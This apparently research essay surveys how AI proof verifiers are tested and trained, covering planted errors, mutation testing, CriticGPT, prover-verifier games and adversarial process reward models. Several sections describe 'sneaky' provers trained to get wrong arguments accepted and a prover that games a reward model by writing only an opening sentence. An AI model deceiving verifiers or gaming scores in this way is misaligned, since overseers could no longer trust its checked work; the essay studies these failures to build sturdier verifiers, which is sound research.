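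Injecting errors into correct proofs only partly avoids this problem. Deleting a case from a proof is a mechanical edit, but the result is wrong only if the remaining cases don't cover the deleted one. Unlike an image classifier, which should ignore tiny changes to its input, a proof verifier often has to react to them, since replacing "<" with "≤" can invalidate a proof.

Image researchers face a similar difficulty once they drop the perturbation ball. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Because the pictures had no labeled original nearby, human judges had to determine the class of each one, and an attack counted only if they all agreed. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating such attacks, still relies on human labels. People can tell a bird from a bicycle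 at a glance, but they often disagree about proofs or overlook errors in them, as the graders did with the solutions that Huang and colleagues reviewed.

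## Whether training on catalogued errors carries over to others

Robustness over a catalog would be much more useful if learning to catch the named errors also made a verifier better at catching unnamed ones. Researchers could measure this kind of transfer directly in image classifiers by testing them on unforeseen attacks. The evidence on proofs is less direct, and much of it comes from deliberately planted errors.

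### Planting an error

To inject an error, a tester takes a correct argument, chooses an error type, alters a step to fit that type, and checks that the result is wrong.

Suppose a proof contains the step "7 divides 3*n*, so 7 divides *n*". This step relies on the lemma that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. To plant a misapplied lemma, the tester replaces 7 with a number that isn't prime. With 6, the step is false, since 6 divides 3*n* for *n* = 2 but doesn't divide *n*. With 8, the step is true because 8 and 3 have no common factor, but the lemma doesn't cover it. A strict grader would reject the step with 8 and a lenient one might let it pass, so the tester can't label it without choosing a standard of proof.

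If the starting argument already contained a mistake, a verifier that objects to that mistake may get credit for finding the planted one. The choice of error types also determines the mix of errors, which may be very different from the mix in any prover's work. Altering the argument can also leave traces. If the line after the altered one still reads "write *n* = 7*k*", a verifier can reject the proof because the numbers don't match, without knowing that the lemma requires a prime. Training on many such proofs could teach it to look for mismatched numbers, which won't help against a prover that misapplies the lemma and then uses the false result consistently.

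In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 faulty Lean proofs from 39,492 correct ones. They replaced a theorem with a related one, replaced a tactic (a command that carries out part of a proof), or hid one or more lines and had a language model fill them in. They kept only the proofs that Lean rejected.

The abandoned methods are at least as informative. When asked to introduce an "interesting" error, a model kept making the same few superficial changes. When asked for a specific, well-known pitfall, it often ignored the request and rewrote unrelated parts of the proof, or even changed the theorem. Many of the altered proofs still compiled, so they contained no error. Translating proofs into an older version of Lean and back also left many of them valid, and the errors that appeared rarely resembled those of someone trying to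 prove the theorem.

Lean filters out the failed attempts automatically. In ordinary prose, a reader has to find them, and volunteers checked only a tenth of the items in PRMBench. A label such as "missing prerequisite" may therefore be a better description of what the tester asked for than of what the model wrote.

"Injection" can also cover quite different procedures. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 pairs of correct and incorrect Lean proofs, 50 for each of five strategies. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions by:

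- changing one detail of a correct proof, such as which hypothesis it uses
- adding comments that defend the mistakes in a failed proof
- writing Python code in place of a Lean proof
- writing a proof with a mistake that models commonly make
- writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails

Only the single-detail strategy starts from a correct proof. The comments and the extra length mainly test whether presentation sways a verifier, and a verifier can reject the Python code without following any mathematics.

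Opus 4.5 also got the best score, picking the correct proof in 59.8% of pairs, but its lead is hard to interpret because it wrote the errors. A model got credit only if it picked the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. No specialized theorem prover scored above 24.4%, which suggests that learning to write Lean proofs carries over poorly to judging them. Some of these provers scored close to zero, though, and a model that always picks the first proof it sees would score zero however well it knew Lean.

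### The coupling effect

Software testers have used planted errors for decades. They make one small change to a program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and call the result a mutant. A good set of tests should fail on the mutant, and testers hope that such tests also catch the more complex faults that programmers actually make. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) called this the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. In its original form, the coupling effect is that test data which can distinguish a correct program from every version with only simple errors is so sensitive that it also exposes more complex errors. The paper presents this as an empirical principle, with no hope of a proof.

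The evidence for coupling between mutants and real faults is fairly good. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, it compared test sets with and without a single test that exposed the fault. A fault counted as coupled if that test also caught mutants that the other tests missed.

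They found coupling for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, for mistakes such as swapped arguments. The remaining 17% had no coupled mutants and no obvious remedy, for example because the fix changed the whole algorithm. A different test might catch the same mutants and still miss the fault, so tests that catch every mutant won't necessarily catch 73% of real faults.

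In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analyzed nearly 15 million mutants at Google and found coupling for high-priority faults there too. They also found that tests that catch one mutant of a line usually catch the others of that line. A study presented at ICST 2022, a software testing conference, confirmed that coupling mostly holds but that testers need more kinds of mutant to capture every fault. The uncoupled faults usually had small fixes, so complexity alone doesn't explain the exceptions.

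The coupling effect depends on having a varied enough set of mutants and on programs being close enough to correct that small changes are a reasonable model of their faults. It also requires that faults rarely hide one another. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call this hiding "fault masking" in *The Theory of Composite Faults*. For example, two sign errors in a calculation can cancel out and leave a correct final answer.

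A software test runs the program, while a verifier reads the argument. A test that sorts 3, 1, 2 and compares the result with 1, 2, 3 will fail whenever a fault changes that output, whatever the fault looks like in the code. This is probably why tests tend to catch or miss mutants of the same line together. A verifier trained on planted errors may instead learn to recognize them by their appearance. If it redoes calculations and looks for counterexamples, it works somewhat like a test, and I expect its training to carry over to other errors more than that of a verifier that scores each step at a glance.

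### Planted errors in training

In a large early experiment with planted errors, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of Python code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so raters knew what to look for in the critiques. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Most of the training data came from this process.

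To check whether the edits contained giveaways, the researchers trained other models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, so the edits left no obvious trace. Larger ones did better, though they may have been recognizing the bugs themselves. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so the critics can't have relied only on the cues that model used.

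Training critics on planted bugs also helped them with natural ones. At the same compute budget, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both kinds. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% for natural ones. This gap is hard to interpret because a person had already caught every natural bug in the test, which favors the human reviewers. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to find. In software testing, Andrews (2005) similarly reported that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while automatically generated mutants resembled real faults.

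During reinforcement learning, CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is good evidence that gaps in a training catalog can carry over to a verifier. A search procedure that forced CriticGPT to comment on more passages made its critiques more comprehensive, so it may still have been able to spot some of the rare errors but stopped mentioning them.

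CriticGPT was also useful outside code. It reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with programming. In 24% of the answers it criticized, human reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The critiques may have swayed some reviewers, but the fourfold difference is encouraging.

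Planted errors add less when a verifier already has many natural ones to learn from. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to judge whether a model had translated a problem correctly into formal logic. They started with 2,591 translations by a model, 697 of them wrong, then added 732 with planted errors such as reversed inequalities. On 950 real translations, the chance that the verifier scored a random correct one above a random wrong one rose from 95.6% to 96.1%. The gain is small and might be due to chance, but there was little room for improvement.

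The repair models of Wang and colleagues had more room to improve, and their gains were very uneven. The table shows how often Goedel-Prover-V2-8B repaired a faulty Lean proof before and after training on all four types of planted error. These figures come from the paper's main results table, but the paper's text gives different figures for some error types.

| Planted error | Share of training data | Repaired before | Repaired after |
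|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped theorem | 60% | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Swapped tactic | 24% | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line rewritten by a model | 7% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines rewritten by a model | 10% | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Swaps made up most of the model's training data, but what it learned from them helped little with the lines that another model had written. However, repairing a proof is a different task from judging one, and none of these types was new to the model.

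### Varied sources of wrong proofs

*ProofVerifier* varies where its wrong proofs come from instead of planting chosen types of error. Several models wrote proofs from scratch, rephrased reference proofs, or filled in key steps that the researchers had hidden, which tends to produce subtle gaps. The resulting training set has 20,904 labeled proofs.

The 8-billion-parameter version judged 76.8% of test proofs correctly, up from 71.6% before training. Training without the variety of prompting methods lowered accuracy to 69.9%. Accuracy rose to only 72.9% without the variety of problem sources and 74.1% without the variety of models. Each of these three versions also had less than half of the training data, so the full version's advantage can't be attributed to variety alone. But the version with fewer models had less data than the one with fewer problem sources and still did better.

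The gains on the three types of error in the test set were more even than those in Lean repair:

| Error type | Wrong proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Made-up conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The trained verifier still accepted about 43% of these wrong proofs. The training data very likely contained all three types, so the gains show that varied training helps on all three, but they don't show that it helps on unseen types.

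Two other comparisons come closer to testing carry-over. OPC-R1-8B starts from the same base model, but its developers trained it on about 3,000 human-labeled proofs from a different collection. It gained 11 points on that collection's test and lost 7 on ProofVerifier's test, while ProofVerifier-8B gained about 5 on each. The ProofVerifier researchers also rewrote their own test proofs in the style of forum posts, textbooks and research articles. On these versions, the gain from training shrank to between 1.5 and 3.3 points, even though the errors were presumably much the same. If a change of style can remove a third or more of the gain, a change in the type of error could plausibly remove more.

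The way the researchers labeled the training proofs may also limit how well the training carries over to other errors. They kept a proof only if all five judgments by three models agreed, then had people check samples. The verifier therefore never trains on proofs with errors that the models disagreed about, and a proof with an error that every model missed is labeled correct unless a person checking the samples catches it.

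### Harder problems and different errors

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used errors that models made on their own rather than planted ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent competition problems, mostly at olympiad level. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics or a related field, then spent more than 500 hours labeling every step of 200 solutions. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, including steps that followed correctly from an earlier mistake.

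Process reward models do badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 78% of the wrong steps, compared with 21% for GPT-5. It scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Both benchmarks use natural errors, so planted errors can't explain this drop. But Hard2Verify has harder problems and stronger solvers, and 78.5% of its items are open-ended, against about 10% in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues do warn that the planted errors in another benchmark, PRMBench, may not resemble natural ones.

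One comparison in Hard2Verify partly separates the effect of the errors' source from that of the problems, because all three solvers worked from the same pool of problems. When used as verifiers, all three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, and GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on Gemini's errors. The source of the errors therefore seems to matter even when the problems are similar. Some of the difference may arise because steps that depend on an earlier mistake are also labeled as errors, so a verifier that spots the early mistake can reject them all. Claude probably produced many such steps, since only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

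Verifiers missed some errors of types that most catalogs would include. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step that equated the coefficients of two polynomials after showing only that they agreed at one point. (The polynomials *x*² and *x* agree at *x* = 1.) It also accepted a case analysis that left out a whole branch. A verifier can evidently learn to catch simple examples of an error type and still miss difficult ones, in which case adding more types to the catalog won't help.

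The gap between process reward models and frontier models has other likely causes. Frontier models can reason at length before they judge a step. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6 without any new training. Pandit and colleagues also point out that process reward models, like Math-Shepherd's, score a step's usefulness rather than its correctness. The gap persists with newer frontier models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, against at most about 60 for process reward models.

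A cleaner test would plant errors in the fully correct Hard2Verify solutions and compare how often verifiers miss them with how often they miss natural errors of the same types. If the rates were similar, problem difficulty would be the better explanation for the low scores. If verifiers caught the planted errors much more often, the way the errors arose would also matter.

### Leaving out one type

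None of these experiments removes one error type from training and then tests the verifier on that type. The ProofVerifier researchers left out sources of proofs, each of which probably contained many types of error. In the Lean repair work, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each type of planted error but reported its results only on that type. Testing each model on the other three types would have given some direct evidence.

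For a verifier, the experiment needs three miss rates for each type *j*. Let *b<sub>j</sub>* be the miss rate before training, *a<sub>j</sub>* the rate after training on all types, and *o<sub>j</sub>* the rate after training on all types except *j*. The share of the improvement that carries over is

$$c_j=\frac{b_j-o_j}{b_j-a_j}.$$

For example, suppose a verifier misses 60% of circular arguments before training, 20% after training on all error types, and 45% after training on all types except circular arguments. Then *c<sub>j</sub>* = 15/40, or about 38%. A value of 1 would mean that the verifier gained nothing from seeing circular arguments in training, and a negative value would mean that training on the other types made it worse at catching them. The ratio is only informative if training on all types clearly helps.

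Several details could spoil the result:

- **Strictness:** A verifier that rejects more of everything will miss fewer errors of every type. The tester should adjust each verifier to accept the same share of correct arguments before comparing miss rates.
- **Overlap:** Leaving out "overconfident falsehoods" means little if the training data still includes steps that contradict established facts. The tester has to remove every example that meets the definition of type *j*, whatever its label, and should also try leaving out groups of related types.
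- **Amount of data:** The tester should replace the removed examples with others, so that the verifiers train on equally large sets.
- **Giveaways:** If the same model planted all the errors, a verifier could recognize that model's editing habits in the type it hasn't seen. Testing on natural errors of type *j* avoids this.

Even a well-run experiment would probably give an optimistic estimate for uncatalogued errors. The base model has almost certainly read about circular arguments in textbooks, so the experiment removes them only from the later training. An error type that has been named and defined is also likely to be easier to recognize than one nobody has noticed. Errors from a prover trained to fool the verifier would be a harder test, because nobody chooses their types in advance.

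## What provers produce when trained against a verifier

Researchers can find error types by rewarding a prover for getting wrong arguments accepted and then reading what it writes, instead of choosing the types by hand. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), machine-learning researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. There is therefore little evidence about the errors themselves, and much of it consists of a few published examples.

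### Helpful and sneaky provers

Anil and colleagues designed the 2021 game with a single prover that always argued for "yes" and a verifier that was rewarded for giving the right answer. The prover therefore helped the verifier when the right answer was "yes" and worked against it when the right answer was "no". In one task, the verifier had to name the color of a plus sign in a small image but could see only the part of the image that the prover pointed it to. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every attempt to pass off a "no" as a "yes", while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

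The order of moves matters in their theory. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer, because the verifier would use any information in them. If the verifier commits first and sees the problem only afterwards, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. This result assumes ideal players, and ordinary neural network training may not reach such an equilibrium.

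In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to grade-school word problems and gave the prover two roles, helpful and sneaky. One model plays both roles with different prompts. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from the starting model and all earlier rounds. The researchers want the verifier to withstand a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to the helpful prover's solutions, because the aim is to catch small errors that make the conclusion wrong.

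"Incorrect" here means that the final answer is wrong. A bad argument for the right answer counts as correct, so the sneaky prover gets no reward for writing one, even though an olympiad grader would care a good deal about such arguments.

The sneaky prover's errors changed over the rounds. In one solution from early in training, the prover answers a question about lemonade sales with several paragraphs on why the seller might have wanted to sell lemonade. In a solution from round 3, it calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3. Every other step is correct, but because of this error the two people sharing the cost pay $100 each instead of $75.

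Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest-rated portion of each solution stayed very bad. Later solutions thus had fewer faults, though GPT-4 could still find them. Human reviewers with a time limit became worse at judging sneaky solutions in a pilot study, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

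The trend has exceptions. Another highly rated solution from round 3 treats November as having 11 days, computes 28 − 11 as 14, and concludes that 14 days separate November 1 from February 28. Most people would spot this immediately. Both round 3 solutions contain errors that nearly any catalog would include, so the sneaky prover had found calculation slips that this verifier missed.

Training for checkability made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a "faithful" translator, which rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. A "sneaky" translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes an argument for a different one. The faithful translator's answers were right 56.9% of the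 time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for the helpful prover in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game.

In one of their examples, people borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the sneaky translator adds yesterday's 42 books twice, gets 210, and writes that the verifier will be "absolutely convinced". By round 8, it writes that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, and gives 126 as the answer. Both numbers are correct, but the text stops before adding them to get 168.

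The faithful translator's text from the same round also stops at 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. So the correct text is no better justified than the wrong one, and a verifier has to do the addition itself to tell them apart. The untrained solver had already made the sneaky translator's mistake on this problem, without any incentive to deceive.

### Adversarial training one step at a time

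Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply the idea to single steps. Their method, APRM, uses the worked solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. A prover takes a correct step and rewrites it, and a process reward model, the verifier in this game, judges the result. Both start as 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Their rewards depend on whether the rewritten step is wrong and whether the verifier accepts it:

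| Rewritten step | Verifier's verdict | Prover's reward | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

The prover loses a point whenever it leaves the step correct, which discourages harmless rewording. The two models train in turns, each getting five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's training examples are original steps, and the rest are steps rewritten by the current prover and earlier versions of it. The older rewrites are meant to stop the verifier from forgetting errors it has already learned to catch.

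Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier by using it to guide four models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best trained baseline, a process reward model called ReST-MCTS. A simple average of the individual scores in their main table gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points, but APRM scored higher for all four models. These figures measure how often the guided model got the right answer, and only indirectly how many errors the verifier caught.

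The prover's errors became harder to spot as training went on. One problem involves a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, all odd numbers on the die double, and after an even roll, all even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the prover listed only 1 and 3 as odd but claimed there were three odd numbers. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every face.

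After 3,000 steps, the prover correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. It then averaged the two and got 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is

$$\frac13\cdot\frac26+\frac23\cdot\frac16=\frac29.$$

The errors progress from miscounting to misreading to a subtle mistake in probability, as one would hope from an adversary. But the progression comes from only one problem, and all three errors would fit under headings such as "calculation error", "misread prompt" and "false rule".

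### Errors the adversary didn't find

The trained verifier repeatedly missed theorems used without their preconditions. In one case it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n},$$

where ⌊√*n*⌋ is √*n* rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate from term to term, but here they come in blocks: three minuses, five pluses, seven minuses and so on. Juneja and colleagues point this out but say that the series converges conditionally. In fact it diverges. The *k*th block has 2*k* + 1 terms of roughly 1/*k* each, so every block adds or subtracts about 2 and the partial sums never settle.

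In another case, the verifier accepted a proof that applied Jensen's inequality to *x*/(1 + *x*²) for all positive *x*, although the function is concave only up to √3. The proof was therefore invalid, even though its conclusion was true.

Misapplied lemmas appear in many hand-written catalogs, including the eight grounds for rejection discussed earlier. A person with such a list would have known to test for them, but the adversarial prover apparently produced too few for the verifier to learn from. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their prover was too small to write convincing examples. Replacing the prover with a 13-billion-parameter model helped more than making the same change to the verifier, which supports their explanation.

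Their mathematics suggests another reason. The training penalizes the prover for moving away from its starting model. If *π*₀(*a*) is the starting model's probability of writing a step *a*, *V*(*a*) is the reward that the step earns on average, and *τ* is the strength of the penalty, the best strategy for the prover is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau}.$$

Juneja and colleagues use this formula to show that the prover never rules out any step completely. But a step can remain extremely rare. Suppose *τ* is 0.2, and compare an error that the verifier always accepts with one that it always catches. Training multiplies the odds of the accepted error relative to the caught one by *e*⁵, about 148. If the starting model was a million times less likely to write the accepted error than the caught one, the trained model is still about 6,700 times less likely to do so. In practice the prover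 may never write the accepted error during training, in which case training never rewards it.

The program that decides whether a rewritten step is wrong adds another limit, because it mainly compares the step with the original. A rewritten step must be between half and twice as long as the original, similar in meaning, and no more than 35% different by edit distance. The program then compares formulas and numerical values, and checks for problems such as division by zero and mismatched units.

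This method suits errors that change a number or a formula. It works poorly for bad arguments for true statements, because the result agrees with the original. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, so a comparison of values would pass it and the prover would lose a point. The same problem arises when a prover misapplies Jensen's inequality to reach a true bound. The program's list includes a check for theorem preconditions, but the paper gives no procedure for it, and checking preconditions in ordinary prose would be much of the verifier's job.

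An error that requires a new construction or a different approach would also fail the similarity test, even if it was convincing. It is unclear how strictly the program enforces these limits, since the prover's text on the die after 3,000 steps differs from the published original by far more than 35%. Even so, the prover can learn only from errors that this program recognizes, and the verifier learns from what the prover writes.

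### When the verifier's score is the only goal

The games above give the prover separate information about whether its argument is correct. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed this information and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to maximize the score of a fixed process reward model, without telling it to deceive the verifier. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US math contest.

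With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. The researchers then rephrased the prover's solutions to a later year's problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained prover, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rephrasing, but little of it can have come from correct mathematics if accuracy on the later problems was as low as on the training problems.

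With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The prover had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This verifier checks for wrong steps and gives a solution the score of its worst step, so a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step to lower its score.

That sentence contains no calculation error, misapplied lemma, circular argument or other faulty inference. A verifier that followed the ParaStepVerifier formula with perfect detectors would also accept it. Requiring every solution to contain an answer would stop this particular trick, but that requirement applies to the whole text, so it would not appear in a list of ways a step can be wrong.

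Tests with planted errors would not have predicted which verifier would fail more badly. Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much each verifier's score dropped when they changed the numbers in a question or added a false assumption to the reasoning. The Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 and 0.78 on average, compared with 0.45 and 0.15 for Skywork. Someone choosing between the two on this evidence would probably have picked Qwen. Deleting the question altogether was a more telling test, and it lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07. The comparison is imperfect because these tests used a larger Skywork model than the training did, and the two verifiers' scores mean different things.

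Training on a process reward model's scores doesn't always end this way. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH and measured its accuracy on 500 test problems, which rose from 76.8% to 86.8% with APRM's verifier and to 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS verifier. Gemma could already solve most of these problems, so training had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce, while the small Qwen prover had almost none on the AIME. The difference in results fits the earlier reweighting calculation, in which the same verifier did much more harm when the prover was rarely right, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

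### Updating the verifier as the prover improves

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a prover and a verifier of full written proofs in turn. The verifier writes a critique and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal errors or severe gaps. The rubric grades errors by severity and doesn't list types, so it doesn't direct the verifier toward particular types.

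At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could give a flawed proof the right score but justify it with a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws in a critique are real and justify the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so the increase partly shows that the verifier had learned to write critiques the meta-verifier rates highly.

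As the prover improves, the verifier trains on the prover's new proofs. To label a proof, the system generates several critiques and has the meta-verifier assess each objection. A proof gets a low score if enough of the critiques that assigned that score hold up, and a score of 1 if no critique finds a genuine flaw. The system sends the remaining proofs to human experts or discards them. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labeling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

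Repeated critiques help with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each critique independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 critiques all miss it only about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, all 64 miss it 94% of the time. The labeling process would then usually mark the proof as correct, and the next verifier would train on it as an example of a good proof, so repeated training can make a blind spot worse.

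Even so, with a great deal of computation, the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. The proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its attempt. This is better evidence of soundness than results from a panel that saw only correct proofs would be, but it covers just 24 problems and doesn't give a miss rate.

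*AdvancedMathBench* takes a similar approach. Its verifier is rewarded for critiques that agree with experts' critiques. It accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes accept it, because a single pass often misses flaws. The system reached an F1 score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5-xhigh's score.

### Catching more errors or moving the gap

Repeated training could expand the set of errors a verifier catches, or it could fix one weakness while creating another. Researchers can check by keeping the provers and verifiers from every round. If the set is growing, later verifiers should still catch the errors of earlier provers, and a new prover should need more training to fool these later verifiers.

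Kirchner and colleagues ran the second part of this test with new sneaky provers. The effort needed to fool a verifier generally rose over the rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. This is good evidence that training did more than replace one gap in the verifiers with another.

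The improvement wasn't universal. When the researchers changed the reward so that correctness took priority over persuading the verifier, the number of steps needed for a successful attack fell between rounds 1 and 3, then recovered. In that version, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can do well on such data by recognizing which prover wrote the text, which won't help against a sneaky prover that imitates the helpful one. When the researchers trained verifiers against provers that simply maximized the score, resistance to other kinds of attack improved in some cases but not in others.

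All of these attacks used the same family of models, the same kind of problem and the same definition of a wrong solution, so they provide little evidence about errors that the prover rarely writes or gets no reward for writing. Anil and colleagues warn of a similar limit in their own stress tests, because a verifier may accept wrong proofs that are hard to find.

APRM's misapplied lemmas show that such gaps can persist through thousands of steps of adversarial training. A stronger prover might eventually expose this gap, but adding misapplied lemmas to the training data by hand would be simpler. A catalog and an adversary are useful together because the adversary finds harder examples of the errors it already makes, while the catalog can supply types it never produces.

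## Errors that no single step contains

A tester can plant a misapplied lemma because it sits in one step of an argument. A whole-argument error is a fault that nobody can locate in any single step.

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that one can color the corners of a triangle *ABC* red or blue so that neighboring corners have different colors. A prover writes:

1. *A* and *B* can have different colors, for example if *A* is red and *B* is blue.
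2. *B* and *C* can have different colors, for example if *B* is red and *C* is blue.
3. *C* and *A* can have different colors, for example if *C* is red and *A* is blue.
4. These are all the pairs of neighbors, so every pair of neighbors can have different colors.

Each step is true and adequately supported if step 4 is read as a claim about each pair separately. But the problem asks for one coloring that works for all three pairs at once, and none exists because two of the three corners must share a color. A verifier that follows the ParaStepVerifier formula would pass all four steps and accept the proof.

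Checking whether the claim is true doesn't solve the problem. For a square, the same argument has four pairs instead of three. The claim is then true because the colors can alternate, but the argument still doesn't prove it.

If the prover had added a fifth step, "so the required coloring exists", that step would be an invalid inference, and a step-by-step verifier could reject it. Whether an error belongs to a step or to the whole argument therefore depends partly on how the prover writes the argument.

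Four kinds of whole-argument error matter most here:

- The prover proves an easier statement than the one in the problem.
- The prover handles each part correctly but never shows that the parts fit together. (The coloring argument has both of these faults.)
- The argument lacks the central idea, and correct but routine work surrounds the gap.
- The argument is so large that nobody can locate its flaw. A bad step exists, but no reader can point to it.

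### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research whose answers had never been public. In February 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on them, and the mathematician who set each question commented on the best answers. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct, and the one to question 10 was more efficient than the mathematician's own solution. Several of the failures were errors in the argument as a whole.

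Question 2 is whether a single function *W* works for every object π in a certain family. In some attempts, the model constructed a *W* that depended on π. That version of the problem is much easier, and its solution is well known. Only some of these attempts included a note about the change. The coloring argument contains the same mistake, because its choice of colors depends on the pair.

The answer to Question 3 must be a random process with a given long-run distribution, and its transition probabilities may not be described with the polynomials that define that distribution. The best answers broke this rule by using Metropolis–Hastings, a general method for building such a process from any distribution's formula. Other answers replaced the polynomials with related ones for which a solution had already been published.

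Question 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The two best answers correctly smoothed the surface near each vertex and then tried to join the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, could tell there had to be a gap before finding it, because the answers put the area around each vertex and edge into a standard position without discussing whether these choices were compatible. Careful reading then showed that one answer claimed the neighborhoods of edges and vertices could be disjoint, although edges end at vertices. In the other, smoothing the vertices changed the surface near the edges, so the method for the edges no longer applied.

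In two other cases, the question's author could show that the whole approach could not work. Question 4 asks about an inequality for polynomials with only real roots. The inequality fails for polynomials in general, so a proof has to use the fact that the roots are real, and the model's attempt never did. For question 7, Shmuel Weinberger observed that the models' proofs used only two properties of the spaces involved. Known examples have both properties and also the feature that the proofs claimed to rule out, so no proof that uses only those properties can work. Weinberger also found a false theorem in the proofs.

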